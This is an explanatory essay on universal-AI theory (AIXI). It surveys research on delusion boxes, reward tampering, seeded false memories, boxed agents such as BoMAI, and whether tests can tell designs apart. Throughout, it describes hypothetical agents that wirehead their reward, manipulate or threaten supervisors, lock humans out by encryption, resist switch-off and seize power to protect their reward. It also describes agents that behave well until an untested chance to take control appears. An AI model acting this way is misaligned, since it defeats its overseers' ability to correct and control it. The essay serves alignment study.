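Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to turn any observation into any other. At first, it passes everything through unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses a program for the box and an action for the world. The world receives only the action, so it can't penalize the agent for using the box.

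Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same general way as AIXI but maximize different things:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Yes, to fake the observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make them predictable |
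| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out, by weight | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects per step if there is a box and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the box delivers a reward of 1 if it exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

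$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent often needs much less evidence. In Ring and Orseau's definition, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the agent could fake the necessary observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to actually reach the goal, it will choose to fake them even if the probability that this works is only slightly above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

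The prediction-seeking agent makes more errors learning a more complex environment. It therefore makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything about the world behind it. Once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence and makes no more errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent learns most from observations it didn't expect. It wrote the box's output itself, so it can't learn anything from that output about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call all of these results statements supported by arguments, not theorems.

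Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes its observations read 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and keeps it there as long as its code survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This is the closest they come to the characteristic behaviour Dewey had in mind. The agent can replace the reward and still see the rest of the world, which helps it avoid danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they may stop seeing threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to protect its code, but survival alone doesn't bring it knowledge.

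In 2012, Hibbard proposed a way for utility maximizers to avoid the delusion box. The agent infers a model of the environment from its record, then calculates utility from the state of the modelled environment instead of from its observations. If it programs the box to show a warm room, its model contains both the box and the cold room behind it, so the utility stays low. But the designer has to specify how to recognize a warm room in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. This requires assumptions about the world, and Hibbard accepted that his method wouldn't work in every environment. The method also doesn't apply to Tyler's agent, because an agent that calculates utility from its own model is no longer a reward maximizer.

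### When tampering pays

The reward device in the reconstruction of Tyler's claim gives the highest possible reward, 1, for every action that matches the target function. If the device never fails, an obedient agent with $H$ steps left receives a total reward of $H$. This is the maximum, so an agent gains nothing by tampering. If tampering requires even one wrong action while the device still works, the agent loses a point.

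Ring and Orseau's inequality leads to the same answer. With $\bar r = 1$, the agent could satisfy it only by giving the box a probability of more than 1, which is impossible. However, the agent gives up nothing by using their box. If it were sure the box worked, it would have no reason to prefer the designer's actions either, because all its actions in the world behind the box would earn the same reward. An agent with some doubt could use the box and still obey, since the designer's actions would earn reward if the box failed.

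Obedience becomes less attractive if the device makes mistakes. Suppose the device gives the wrong reward a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and the agent is sure that $k$ wrong actions would give it complete control. Obeying is worth $(1-\varepsilon)H$. Tampering is worth $k\varepsilon$ during the takeover and 1 per step afterwards. Tampering is therefore better if

$$H > \frac{k(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

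With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 steps left, taking control of its reward is worthwhile for the agent if it requires 10 wrong actions or fewer. Over a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles, it is worthwhile even if it requires 43 million wrong actions.

This is a problem for a designer who puts errors into the seeded memories so that the agent won't abandon the rule after one wrong reward. An error rate of 1% also teaches the agent that a takeover might be worthwhile. A rate of 0.1% is safer, because a takeover would then be worthwhile within 1,000 steps only if it required a single wrong action. One wrong reward would then lower the weight of the designer's rule by about 10 bits instead of 6.6, but the rule would still be well ahead of one that changes at an arbitrary time.

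The agent may also have an incentive to protect a device that works perfectly. Suppose it assigns a 2% chance to someone switching the device off halfway through the agent's 1,000 remaining steps. Obedience then loses 10 points on average. If the agent could prevent the switch-off with fewer than 10 wrong actions, it would do so. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an extreme version, in which an agent takes over the world and neutralizes everyone who might threaten its reward, so that it can receive the maximum for the rest of its life.

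Dewey's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for a reward maximizer that has a limited lifetime and expects to receive full reward for obeying, without interruptions. But no real device is perfectly reliable, and the longer the agent has left to run, the more it could gain from tampering, while what it would lose by taking over may stay the same.

### Two readings of the same reward

The agent discussed so far knows what would happen if it tampered with its reward. AIXI has to infer this from its record, which fits two hypotheses. One is that reward follows the designer's rule, whatever happens to the equipment. The other is the rival hypothesis mentioned earlier, that the agent receives whatever the reward channel reads. They make different predictions only if the agent interferes with the channel and then takes a wrong action.

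*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) finds this ambiguity in any agent that learns its goal from observations. If people send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that". For AIXI, the earlier paper by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter gives the similar example of a hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. They expect this hypothesis to end up with most of the weight because it is true.

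More memories of the same sort can't change the ratio between the weights of the two readings, so the one with the shorter program keeps its advantage. In the example with two lights and two buttons, the designer's rule should have a large advantage, because its program needs only the lights and the rule. A program for the channel reading also needs a device, a channel and some way for the agent to reach them. If this takes 50 more bits, the channel reading has about a quadrillionth of the weight of the designer's rule.

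Richer observations could reverse this. Suppose the agent has a camera that shows a room with cables, a technician and the device. Any program that fits the record must produce these images, and the shortest may be one that simulates the room. In that simulation, cutting the right cable changes the reward automatically, so the designer's reading needs extra code to keep the reward unaffected by interference with the device.

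Even then, the ambiguity alone doesn't make the agent tamper, because both readings predict full reward for obedience if the device never fails. The channel reading therefore doesn't count toward the combined weight of rivals that must stay below $1/(H+1)$ to guarantee obedience. It becomes dangerous when it also predicts errors or interruptions that the agent could prevent.

### Memories of punished tampering

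The designer could try to separate the two interpretations by adding invented episodes in which the agent tampers with the device and then receives nothing. These episodes would discourage the agent from using the same methods again, but they wouldn't refute the interpretation that reward is whatever the channel reads. Every recorded reward is by definition a value the channel read, so under that interpretation a 0 after tampering shows only that the attempt failed, and another method might succeed.

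In a small enough world, the designer can show the agent that every method of taking control of its reward fails. An agent that lives for one three-step episode, with two lights and two buttons, can only press buttons three times. There are 64 possible episodes, one for each combination of a light sequence and a press sequence, and they include any presses that could open the device. If the agent has seen all of them followed by the rewards that the designer's rule prescribes, the only remaining danger is a reward rule that changes at the start of the agent's episode or depends on what came before it. In a larger world, the designer can't show everything and has to rely on the agent to generalize.

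The agent might generalize wrongly. Suppose the designer includes examples of forty methods of tampering, each followed by a reward of 0. The agent could conclude that tampering always leads to a reward of 0, that it does so only when someone notices, or that it does so only with these forty methods. The designer can rule out the second conclusion by inventing episodes in which nobody notices and the reward is still 0. The third is harder to rule out, because the designer can't write an example of a method that nobody has thought of. An agent much more intelligent than its designer is likely to find such a method.

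These memories may also be false. If tampering would really bring a reward of 1, a single accidental success after the start is evidence against their lesson. But AIXI won't test the lesson on purpose as long as it expects more reward from obeying. In a short life, it could therefore believe a false lesson to the end, much as it could believe the threat in a dogmatic prior. The designer could make the lesson true by building a detector that cuts off the reward after any interference, but the agent might be able to tamper with the detector too.

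### Who supplies the reward

The number of methods the memories have to cover depends on where the reward comes from. Everitt and Hutter compare three arrangements. In the first, a program written in advance calculates the reward. In the second, a person supplies it directly, for instance with a remote control. In the third, a separate component called a reward predictor learns from people what they want and calculates the reward accordingly.

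Tyler's device belongs to the first arrangement because its target function is fixed before the start. The agent can interfere with the reward signal, the function that calculates it, or the observations the function uses. In one of Everitt and Hutter's invented examples, a program that looks after computer systems finds a variable in memory that is almost perfectly correlated with its reward. It discovers that changing this variable can raise the reward far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the whole system with its own secret key so that nobody can lower the reward again. Simulation optimization would remove the incentive to interfere with the signal or the function, but it would also turn the agent into a utility maximizer.

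If a person supplies the reward, the agent can also manipulate that person. Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that responds only to the owner's fingerprint and sends its signal through an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's record collection hostage and breaks one record each time it gets less than the maximum reward. Other hypothetical agents give their supervisors a drug that makes them approve of everything, or implant false memories of the agents' good deeds. The agent's seeded memories would have to cover drugs, threats and deception as well as tampering with hardware. The rule would also be harder to learn, since the person may base the rewards on things that the agent can't see.

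Everitt and Hutter prefer the reward predictor because the agent can score imagined futures with the predictor's current function while people keep correcting it. However, the agent could manipulate the feedback used to make those corrections. In their example, a city's AI learns what residents want through a website, discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon approves all of its own actions.

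### A reward maximizer in a sealed room

A designer can try to arrange the agent's situation so that tampering really doesn't increase its reward, instead of teaching the agent that it doesn't. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a variant of AIXI called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until then, and by that time it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world.

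BoMAI also differs from AIXI in how it explores. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose all the actions in an episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes has a finite expected value. The probability can exceed 10% in only finitely many episodes, because each such episode adds more than 0.01 to the sum. They also prove that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor.

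BoMAI is a serious counterexample to the idea that all very intelligent reward maximizers seek power over the world. Tyler's designer could copy the arrangement by giving an agent a single episode in a sealed room, but the proof wouldn't apply directly to AIXI, because it requires a prior that limits how much memory an environment program may use, and a further assumption that Cohen and colleagues could support only with empirical evidence. Even with both, the proof guarantees only that BoMAI will eventually learn that influencing the outside world won't raise its reward. The result also doesn't cover what happens inside the room, where the agent could still try to persuade or threaten the operator into giving it a higher reward.

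## Self-destruction, false memories and agents that are part of the world

Two features of AIXI explain why Tyler excluded self-destructive acts from his claim. The first is that a percept follows every action in AIXI's history, so seeded memories can't show the agent being rewarded for an action that destroyed it. If the designer adds a memory of leaping off a cliff, any percept that follows it implies that the agent survived.

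AIXI also doesn't represent itself as part of its environment, because none of its candidate environments contains the machine that does its calculations. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating the player. AIXI can still expect its own end, though only indirectly.

### Death as missing probability

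Some environment programs return percepts for a while and then run forever without returning another. No general procedure can identify all of these programs, so the universal prior has to include them. Suppose that after a certain action, programs with three quarters of the weight return a percept and the others return nothing. The probabilities of all possible next percepts then add up to 0.75. A function that assigns probabilities whose total may be less than 1 is called a semimeasure.

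Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. After history $h$ and action $a$, an environment $\nu$ gives this probability as

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy needs a complete history to work from.

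Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, dying in this sense has exactly the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even though no one assigned death a reward. Expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, so a future missing from the sum and a future in which every reward is 0 both add nothing.

Their formula counts the rewards an agent collects before it dies. The formula given earlier for AIXI includes only programs that return percepts all the way to the last cycle, so a program that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it gave before stopping.

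### Why shifting the rewards matters

Adding the same number to every reward is harmless only if every possible life has the same length. If some actions can end the agent's life, an agent that lives longer receives the added number more times, while the value of being dead remains 0.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains a convenient example. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half of the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount is $\tfrac12$ for the first reward, $\tfrac14$ for the second and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth

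$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1.$$

An agent that always chooses the risky action is still alive after $t$ steps with probability $2^{-t}$, so its policy is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23.$$

The agent therefore plays safe. If the designer subtracts $c$ from both rewards, the safe policy is worth $1-c$ and the risky one $(2-c)/3$:

| Amount subtracted | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better policy |
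|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | Risky |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 | Risky |

The agent starts to risk its life while both rewards are still positive. With 3 subtracted, an action that meant certain death would be worth 0, which is more than either policy.

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

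*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that missing probability really represents death, since it may only mean that some programs have stopped making predictions. An alternative is to treat the gap as ignorance, consider every way of filling it with ordinary probabilities, and judge each policy by its worst case. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step after the gap. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Subtracting a number from every reward lowers the worst case too, so the choice of policy stays the same. The reward-shift result therefore applies only to agents that, like AIXI, count missing futures as zero.

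### Could the designer obtain a self-destructive act?

Making every reward negative wouldn't work for Tyler's designer, because the agent would take the first fatal action it found and ignore the rest of the table. A designer who wants ten particular actions followed by self-destruction could instead use episodes of 30 steps, where each matching action in the first ten steps earns 1 and every action in the other twenty earns −1. A complete episode is worth at most −10, but taking the ten right actions and then self-destructing earns 10, so that is the agent's best plan.

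This requires negative rewards, which Hutter's framework doesn't allow, and the agent must at least slightly suspect that the fatal action will kill it. Every action in the last twenty steps gives the same negative reward, so the agent will choose whichever it thinks is most likely to kill it.

Seeded memories tend to weaken such suspicions. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, which returns the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a step with a 10% risk of death, the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one falls by 10%, so after 50 such steps it has fallen by a factor of about 194. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't update its weights after it dies.

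They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the sequence of actions it takes, even if the true risk never goes away. The estimate needn't fall for an action it never tries. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe. The designer would therefore have to leave the fatal action out of the memories. AIXI's suspicion that the action is fatal would have to come from the prior or from indirect evidence, such as images of other machines breaking.

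It is simpler to lie to the agent about survival. To AIXI, a jump off a cliff is an output symbol, so the designer can write memories in which jumping earned 1 and the next episode began as usual. This is the ordinary seeding procedure, with no negative rewards. The agent would jump because it expected a reward. It might not jump if the rest of its record gave it good reason to think that falls destroy machines, because that evidence would raise the probability that jumping becomes fatal after the start.

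Tyler's exclusion is therefore stricter than necessary when the only self-destructive act is the last action in the table. It is still necessary for any table that continues after the fatal action, because no agent would be left to carry out the remaining entries.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They present this tentatively and warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Their theorems suggest another problem, which is that an agent that tries to destroy itself and fails becomes more confident that it can't die.

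### Can an agent tell that its memories are false?

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could know that something had altered its memory. In their model, the environment returns a complete record at every step, and the agent treats that record as its true history.

They prove that some false records are detectable. A deterministic agent can work out what it would have done at each point in the record, and if a recorded action differs, the record is false. Tyler's seeded memories would fail this test badly because they have to include wrong actions. If coin tosses chose between two actions at each of 48 steps, the chance that every action would match a given agent's choice is about one in 280 trillion.

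AIXI doesn't perform this test, because its formula doesn't depend on who chose the recorded actions. No environment program could perform the test for it either. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any environment it considers. False memories therefore influence AIXI as much as true ones would. An agent that did perform the test might reject all the false ones.

A false record can also pass the test. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the agent act for, say, ten steps, then deletes the last five from the record and changes the last remaining observation. The record looks genuine because the agent did take all the actions left in it. The environment can do this repeatedly. A designer could similarly let the agent live in a simulated world before the start and keep the record. But the agent might then never try some of the actions whose results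 the designer wants to show, and showing those results was one reason to invent the memories.

A reliable watch would reveal missing steps. It would also expose seeded memories, because the record would cover a million cycles when the watch had only just started, unless the designer also set the watch. Orseau and Ring argue that even with a watch, an environment can deceive a reinforcement learner any number of times. In some environments, the learner eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable. The environment can then prepare two records that both fit the learner's behaviour and keep switching between them. They think a knowledge-seeking agent is safer because its actions stay unpredictable, so an environment could alter its record only a finite number of times without detection. Both arguments are informal, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in the second.

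### Changing the record after the start

Anyone who can rewrite AIXI's record after the start can take control from the designer. If there are two actions, swapping the 0s and 1s in the recorded rewards teaches AIXI to do the opposite of what the designer wanted. The designer could also rewrite the record, replacing each real reward with the one that the rule predicts. AIXI acts on what its record contains, so the designer would then not need a reward device.

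Erasing an agent's memories can make random behaviour earn more reward than deterministic behaviour. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that keeps giving the agent the same memory and rewards it only if its action differs from one it took earlier. A deterministic agent always responds to the same memory in the same way, so it earns nothing. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin is rewarded half of the time. The earlier argument that rewards can't favour random behaviour depends on the agent remembering its whole history, so it doesn't apply when a designer can erase memories.

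Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false. The agent doesn't know how many steps have passed, so it weights each environment by how likely that environment was to produce the agent's present memory at some time. It also doesn't know what actions it took, so it averages over all possible action sequences.

Suppose that such an agent finds 1,000 ones in its memory. One explanation is an environment that copies the agent's actions into its memory. With two possible actions, the agent must then have chosen 1 a thousand times in a row, which takes 1,000 bits to specify. Another explanation is an environment that prints 1,000 ones whatever the agent does. This takes about 17 bits plus a constant, so it is far more probable. If the memory is a random string instead, both explanations take about 1,000 bits. The agent would therefore tend to doubt that an orderly memory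 records its own actions. A designer could reduce this doubt by choosing the seeded actions by coin toss instead of working through them in order.

### The agent and the machine that runs it

Dewey distinguished an agent, a function from histories to actions, from an "agent implementation", a machine in the world that follows the function only while it stays intact. Tyler's claim is about the function, so a designer who wants the behaviour in practice also needs the machine to keep running and its memory to stay unaltered.

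If there is a 0.1% chance at each step that something breaks the machine, it will complete a table of 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time, however good its memories are. AIXI is also likely to underestimate this risk, because the long memories that make rival reward rules improbable also lead it to treat the recorded actions as safe. Surviving a million real steps at that rate would reduce the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one by a factor of more than $10^{434}$, and a million invented steps have the same effect.

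This helps the designer, because an agent with positive rewards would have a reason to abandon the table and protect itself if it thought it might be destroyed. The memories make destruction seem much less likely to the agent. But if the machine really is at risk, the agent won't do anything to save it.

Orseau and Ring also proposed the most extreme embedded model that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. This leaves nothing outside the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful, and they study a smaller change to AIXI instead.

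### An agent that predicts its own actions

Their version, joint AIXI, uses programs that generate the entire history, actions included. A program gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If program $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and gives probability $\nu_i(ha)$ to the history and the action under consideration, its new weight is

$$w_i(ha) \;\propto\; w_i\,\nu_i(ha)$$

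The agent thus treats its own actions as evidence about what kind of world it is in, which Ortega's imitating agent is designed to avoid.

This makes the choice of seeded actions more important. Suppose that every seeded action was right and received a reward of 1, and that only two programs fit. An orderly program generates only right actions and rewards only right actions. A careless program generates actions by coin toss and gives a reward of 1 for any of them. Suppose also that the orderly program has 1,000 times the weight of the careless one.

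Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of only about 0.001 from a wrong action, because the orderly program predicts no reward for it. Joint AIXI first weights each program by how well it predicted the wrong action. The orderly program gave that action a probability of zero, so only the careless program remains. Joint AIXI therefore expects a reward of 1 from the wrong action and has no reason to obey. From its memories of perfect behaviour, it has learned that it always behaves well, but nothing useful about what happens if it doesn't.

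Including mistakes among the seeded actions solves this. If a coin chooses those actions and the rest of the invented world is computable, a single program can describe the whole process. Solomonoff's error bound then covers joint AIXI's predictions during the memories, for both right and wrong actions.

The guarantee no longer holds once joint AIXI begins to choose its own actions. Its policy isn't among the programs it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They show that learning can then fail even in the simplest environment they use, where each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequence of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule, though any such sequence must be uncomputable.

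Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the agent rescales its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly along the history that occurs, whatever the actions are. This result covers a reliable reward device in a deterministic world, but not a device that makes random errors, and they doubt that it extends to random environments. They also don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce the troublesome action sequences, so its failure in practice is unproven.

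Joint AIXI has another disadvantage for the designer. Its seeded actions look random until the start, and an obedient agent's actions are all correct afterwards. With two possible actions, a program that describes this change saves one bit at every later step compared with a program that treats the actions as random throughout. If the start is near cycle one million, specifying it takes about 20 bits, so the program catches up after a few dozen steps. It can then describe a change in the reward rule 30 steps after the start with only a few more bits, because it has already specified the start. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have to model its own actions, so it gives no extra weight to programs that specify the start.

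### Agents that expect to make mistakes

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines an agent called Self-AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter explain that this agent is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and that it plans only one step ahead, relying on predictions of its own actions for later steps.

Seeded mistakes would teach such an agent to expect more mistakes. This does little harm if the reward device pays for each match separately, because obeying now still earns one more point. It does matter if the device stops paying after the first mistake, because the earlier threshold of one half for the rivals' combined weight assumed an agent that plans to obey throughout. If the agent expects to be right only half of the time in future, obeying now is worth only about $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 2$ under the designer's rule. With $H$ steps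 left and rivals of weight $w$ that might pay the maximum for a deviation, obedience is guaranteed to be better only if

$$2(1-w) > wH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w < \frac{2}{H+2}$$

For 1,000 steps this is about 0.2%, so the harsher device keeps almost none of its advantage until the agent has seen enough of its own good behaviour.

### Agents that include themselves in their hypotheses

Joint AIXI's learning problem arises because its own policy is outside the set of programs it considers. Researchers have removed this obstacle with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can call the oracle. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

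*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to define agents that jointly predict their percepts and their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent as well as its environment. The agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, and reflective oracles allow them to include it. The agent's actions no longer have to be treated as an adversary's, so the failure that Wyeth and Hutter proved for joint AIXI is not a general obstacle to embedded agents.

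These agents can behave differently from AIXI even with the same rewards. Meulemans and colleagues discuss two identical agents that each choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice can therefore decide to cooperate. Tyler's device rewards an agent only for its own actions, so this difference wouldn't affect it.

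The seeded memories are a bigger difficulty. The universal prior gives less weight to hypotheses in which something changes when the agent starts. But if the agent also models itself, the true hypothesis includes such a change, because the designer chose the actions before the start and the agent chose those after it. As its beliefs converge on the truth, the agent would eventually discover that its early memories aren't its own.

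An agent that can represent its own hardware might also infer from other evidence that jumping off a cliff would destroy it, even if it has false memories of surviving many jumps. In that case, false memories that could make AIXI destroy itself would be less likely to have that effect on this agent.

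## What behaviour can reveal about an agent's design

If seeding works, an observer sees an agent that gives the chosen response to every string of observations. A utility maximizer built by Dewey's construction would give the same responses. Tyler thought this undermined Dewey's view that the two designs behave differently, but the 2011 debate ran three claims together:

- A finite record of behaviour fits more than one design.
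- Designers can configure either design to produce the same range of finite behaviours.
- Design makes no difference to what an agent will do.

A finite record of behaviour fits several designs. If Tyler's claim is true, then together with Dewey's proof it shows that the two designs can produce the same range of behaviour. But an agent's design could still affect what it will do.

Suppose that two designs can each produce all 128 policies of the three-cycle world described earlier. A factory configures the first design at random, so each policy has a 1 in 128 chance. It configures the second with a process that produces "always press left" half of the time. A single record of an agent pressing left three times doesn't prove which design it has, because either design can produce that behaviour. But "always press left" is 64 times as likely from the second design, so knowing an agent's design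 helps to predict its behaviour.

Matthew Graves makes a similar point in comments that the AI researcher Ngo collected in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. He accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that maximizing randomly picked utility functions, with simple ones favoured, will produce a different distribution of behaviours than randomly picking control systems. Keeping something at a steady level, for example, seems easier to express as a control system. Ben Garfinkel cautions in the same discussion that most possible car designs lack a working steering wheel, but this hardly constrains someone designing a car. Likewise, what a design typically does needn't constrain a designer who configures it with care.

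The claims also differ in scope. Tyler's designer can find a configuration for every finite table, but that doesn't determine what the agent does after the table's last entry.

### One step past the tests

A hypothetical sorting room has a red light, a green light, two buttons and two bins. At each step, one light comes on and a parcel arrives. One button sends the parcel to the left bin, and the other sends it to the right bin. Parcels that arrive under the red light belong in the left bin, and those that arrive under the green light belong in the right bin. The agent's actions don't affect the lights.

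One agent is a reward maximizer. A device gives it a reward of 1 for each correctly sorted parcel and 0 for each mistake, but fails to reward one correct parcel in twenty. The other is a utility maximizer whose utility is the number of correctly sorted parcels. Both understand the room perfectly.

For the first $L$ steps, the agents can only press buttons. Both sort every parcel correctly, because a correct choice adds 0.95 to the first agent's expected reward and 1 to the second agent's utility. No test of $L$ steps or fewer can distinguish them, however large $L$ is.

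At step $L+1$ a cover opens and reveals a lever. Pulling it takes one step, during which the agent sorts no parcel, and afterwards the device gives a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does. Suppose 100 steps remain. The reward maximizer expects a total reward of 95 from sorting and 99 from pulling the lever, so it pulls the lever. The utility maximizer expects to sort 100 parcels if it ignores the lever and at most 99 if it pulls the lever, so it keeps sorting.

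The test's result depends on when the lever is offered. With $H$ steps left, sorting is worth $0.95H$ to the reward maximizer and the lever is worth $H-1$, so it prefers the lever only if $H > 20$. A tester who reveals the lever ten steps before the end of a trial will see both agents sort parcels, and may wrongly conclude that neither would ever take control of its reward.

Tyler's designer could respond by seeding memories in which pulling the lever never yields reward, and the two agents would then act the same way at step $L+1$ as well. But the tester could offer a second lever that doesn't appear in the memories, which would tempt the reward maximizer unless it expected full reward for obeying. If the two designs do behave differently, they may do so only in a situation that nobody has tested.

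### Moore's experiments

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sequential machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Its present state determines its output, and its present state and the next input determine its next state.

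Two machines each have a button and a lamp. The first has two states, and each press switches the lamp on or off. The second cycles through three states: off, on, off.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | off | on | off | on |
| Three-state machine | off | on | off | off |

An experimenter who stops after two presses can't tell which machine is which. A third press settles it.

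Moore showed that the number of states limits how long such an experiment has to be. If some experiment can tell apart two machines with $n$ and $m$ states, then an experiment with $n+m-1$ outputs is enough. We can sort all $n+m$ states into groups that experiments of a given length can't separate. A single output gives at least two groups, and each extra output splits at least one group until no experiment of any length could split them further. There can be at most $n+m$ groups, so the splitting must finish by output $n+m-1$. For the two lamps this is $2+3-1=4$ outputs, which is the number needed.

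The guarantee depends on knowing how many states the machine might have. Moore also proved that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, some different machine would have given the same results. For example, a lamp could alternate between on and off for a million presses and then stay off. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has a finite number of states, but that number can be as large as $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, so the guaranteed length is useless in practice. The guarantee doesn't cover AIXI at all, because AIXI isn't a finite machine.

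Experiments can also destroy the information they are meant to find. Moore described a machine in which any two possible starting states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment can reveal which state the machine started in. A first input that helps distinguish one pair of starting states sends another pair to the same state, and later inputs cannot tell that pair apart. Testing an agent that learns is difficult for a similar reason, because each test becomes part of the agent's history and may change how it responds to the next one.

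### Lookup tables

Moore's two lamps eventually behave differently. But in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block considered two systems that match in everything they do and would have done given different stimuli. He argued that one might still be intelligent and the other not, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

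Block's example is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. It can answer as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought the intelligence belonged to the programmers. Nobody could build the list, because there are about $10^{43}$ possible messages of even 30 characters, using only letters and spaces.

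In his reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting love poetry that another man whispers to him. Whoever is right about intelligence, the machine clearly works differently from a person. Conversation would not reveal this until the hour was over, when the table would have no more entries but a person could go on talking.

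A seeded AIXI might use unlimited computation to produce responses that a table with 14 entries could supply. This is almost the reverse of Block's machine, which uses trivial processing to produce responses that seem to require intelligence.

Adam Gleave, another contributor to the discussion that Ngo collected, used a lookup table to criticize Evan Hubinger's definition of a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that internally runs a search or optimization process. Gleave imagined a system A that runs such a search and a possibly gigantic table B that gives the same outputs. Only A fits the definition, but B would do everything A does, including turning against people after a period of good behaviour. Gleave preferred to ask whether a system still pursues its training goal in an environment it hasn't seen before.

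Ngo replied that lookup tables are such extreme cases that they tend to mislead our intuitions. He also thought that a behavioural definition would need hypotheses about causes anyway. If a system stops pursuing its goal in a new environment, it might have a different goal, it might not be clever enough, or the test might be bad. If it keeps pursuing the goal, it might do so only because it has worked out that this is how to survive. Jaan Tallinn added that someone has to run the original computation to fill in the table, so the table only moves the optimization to an earlier stage.

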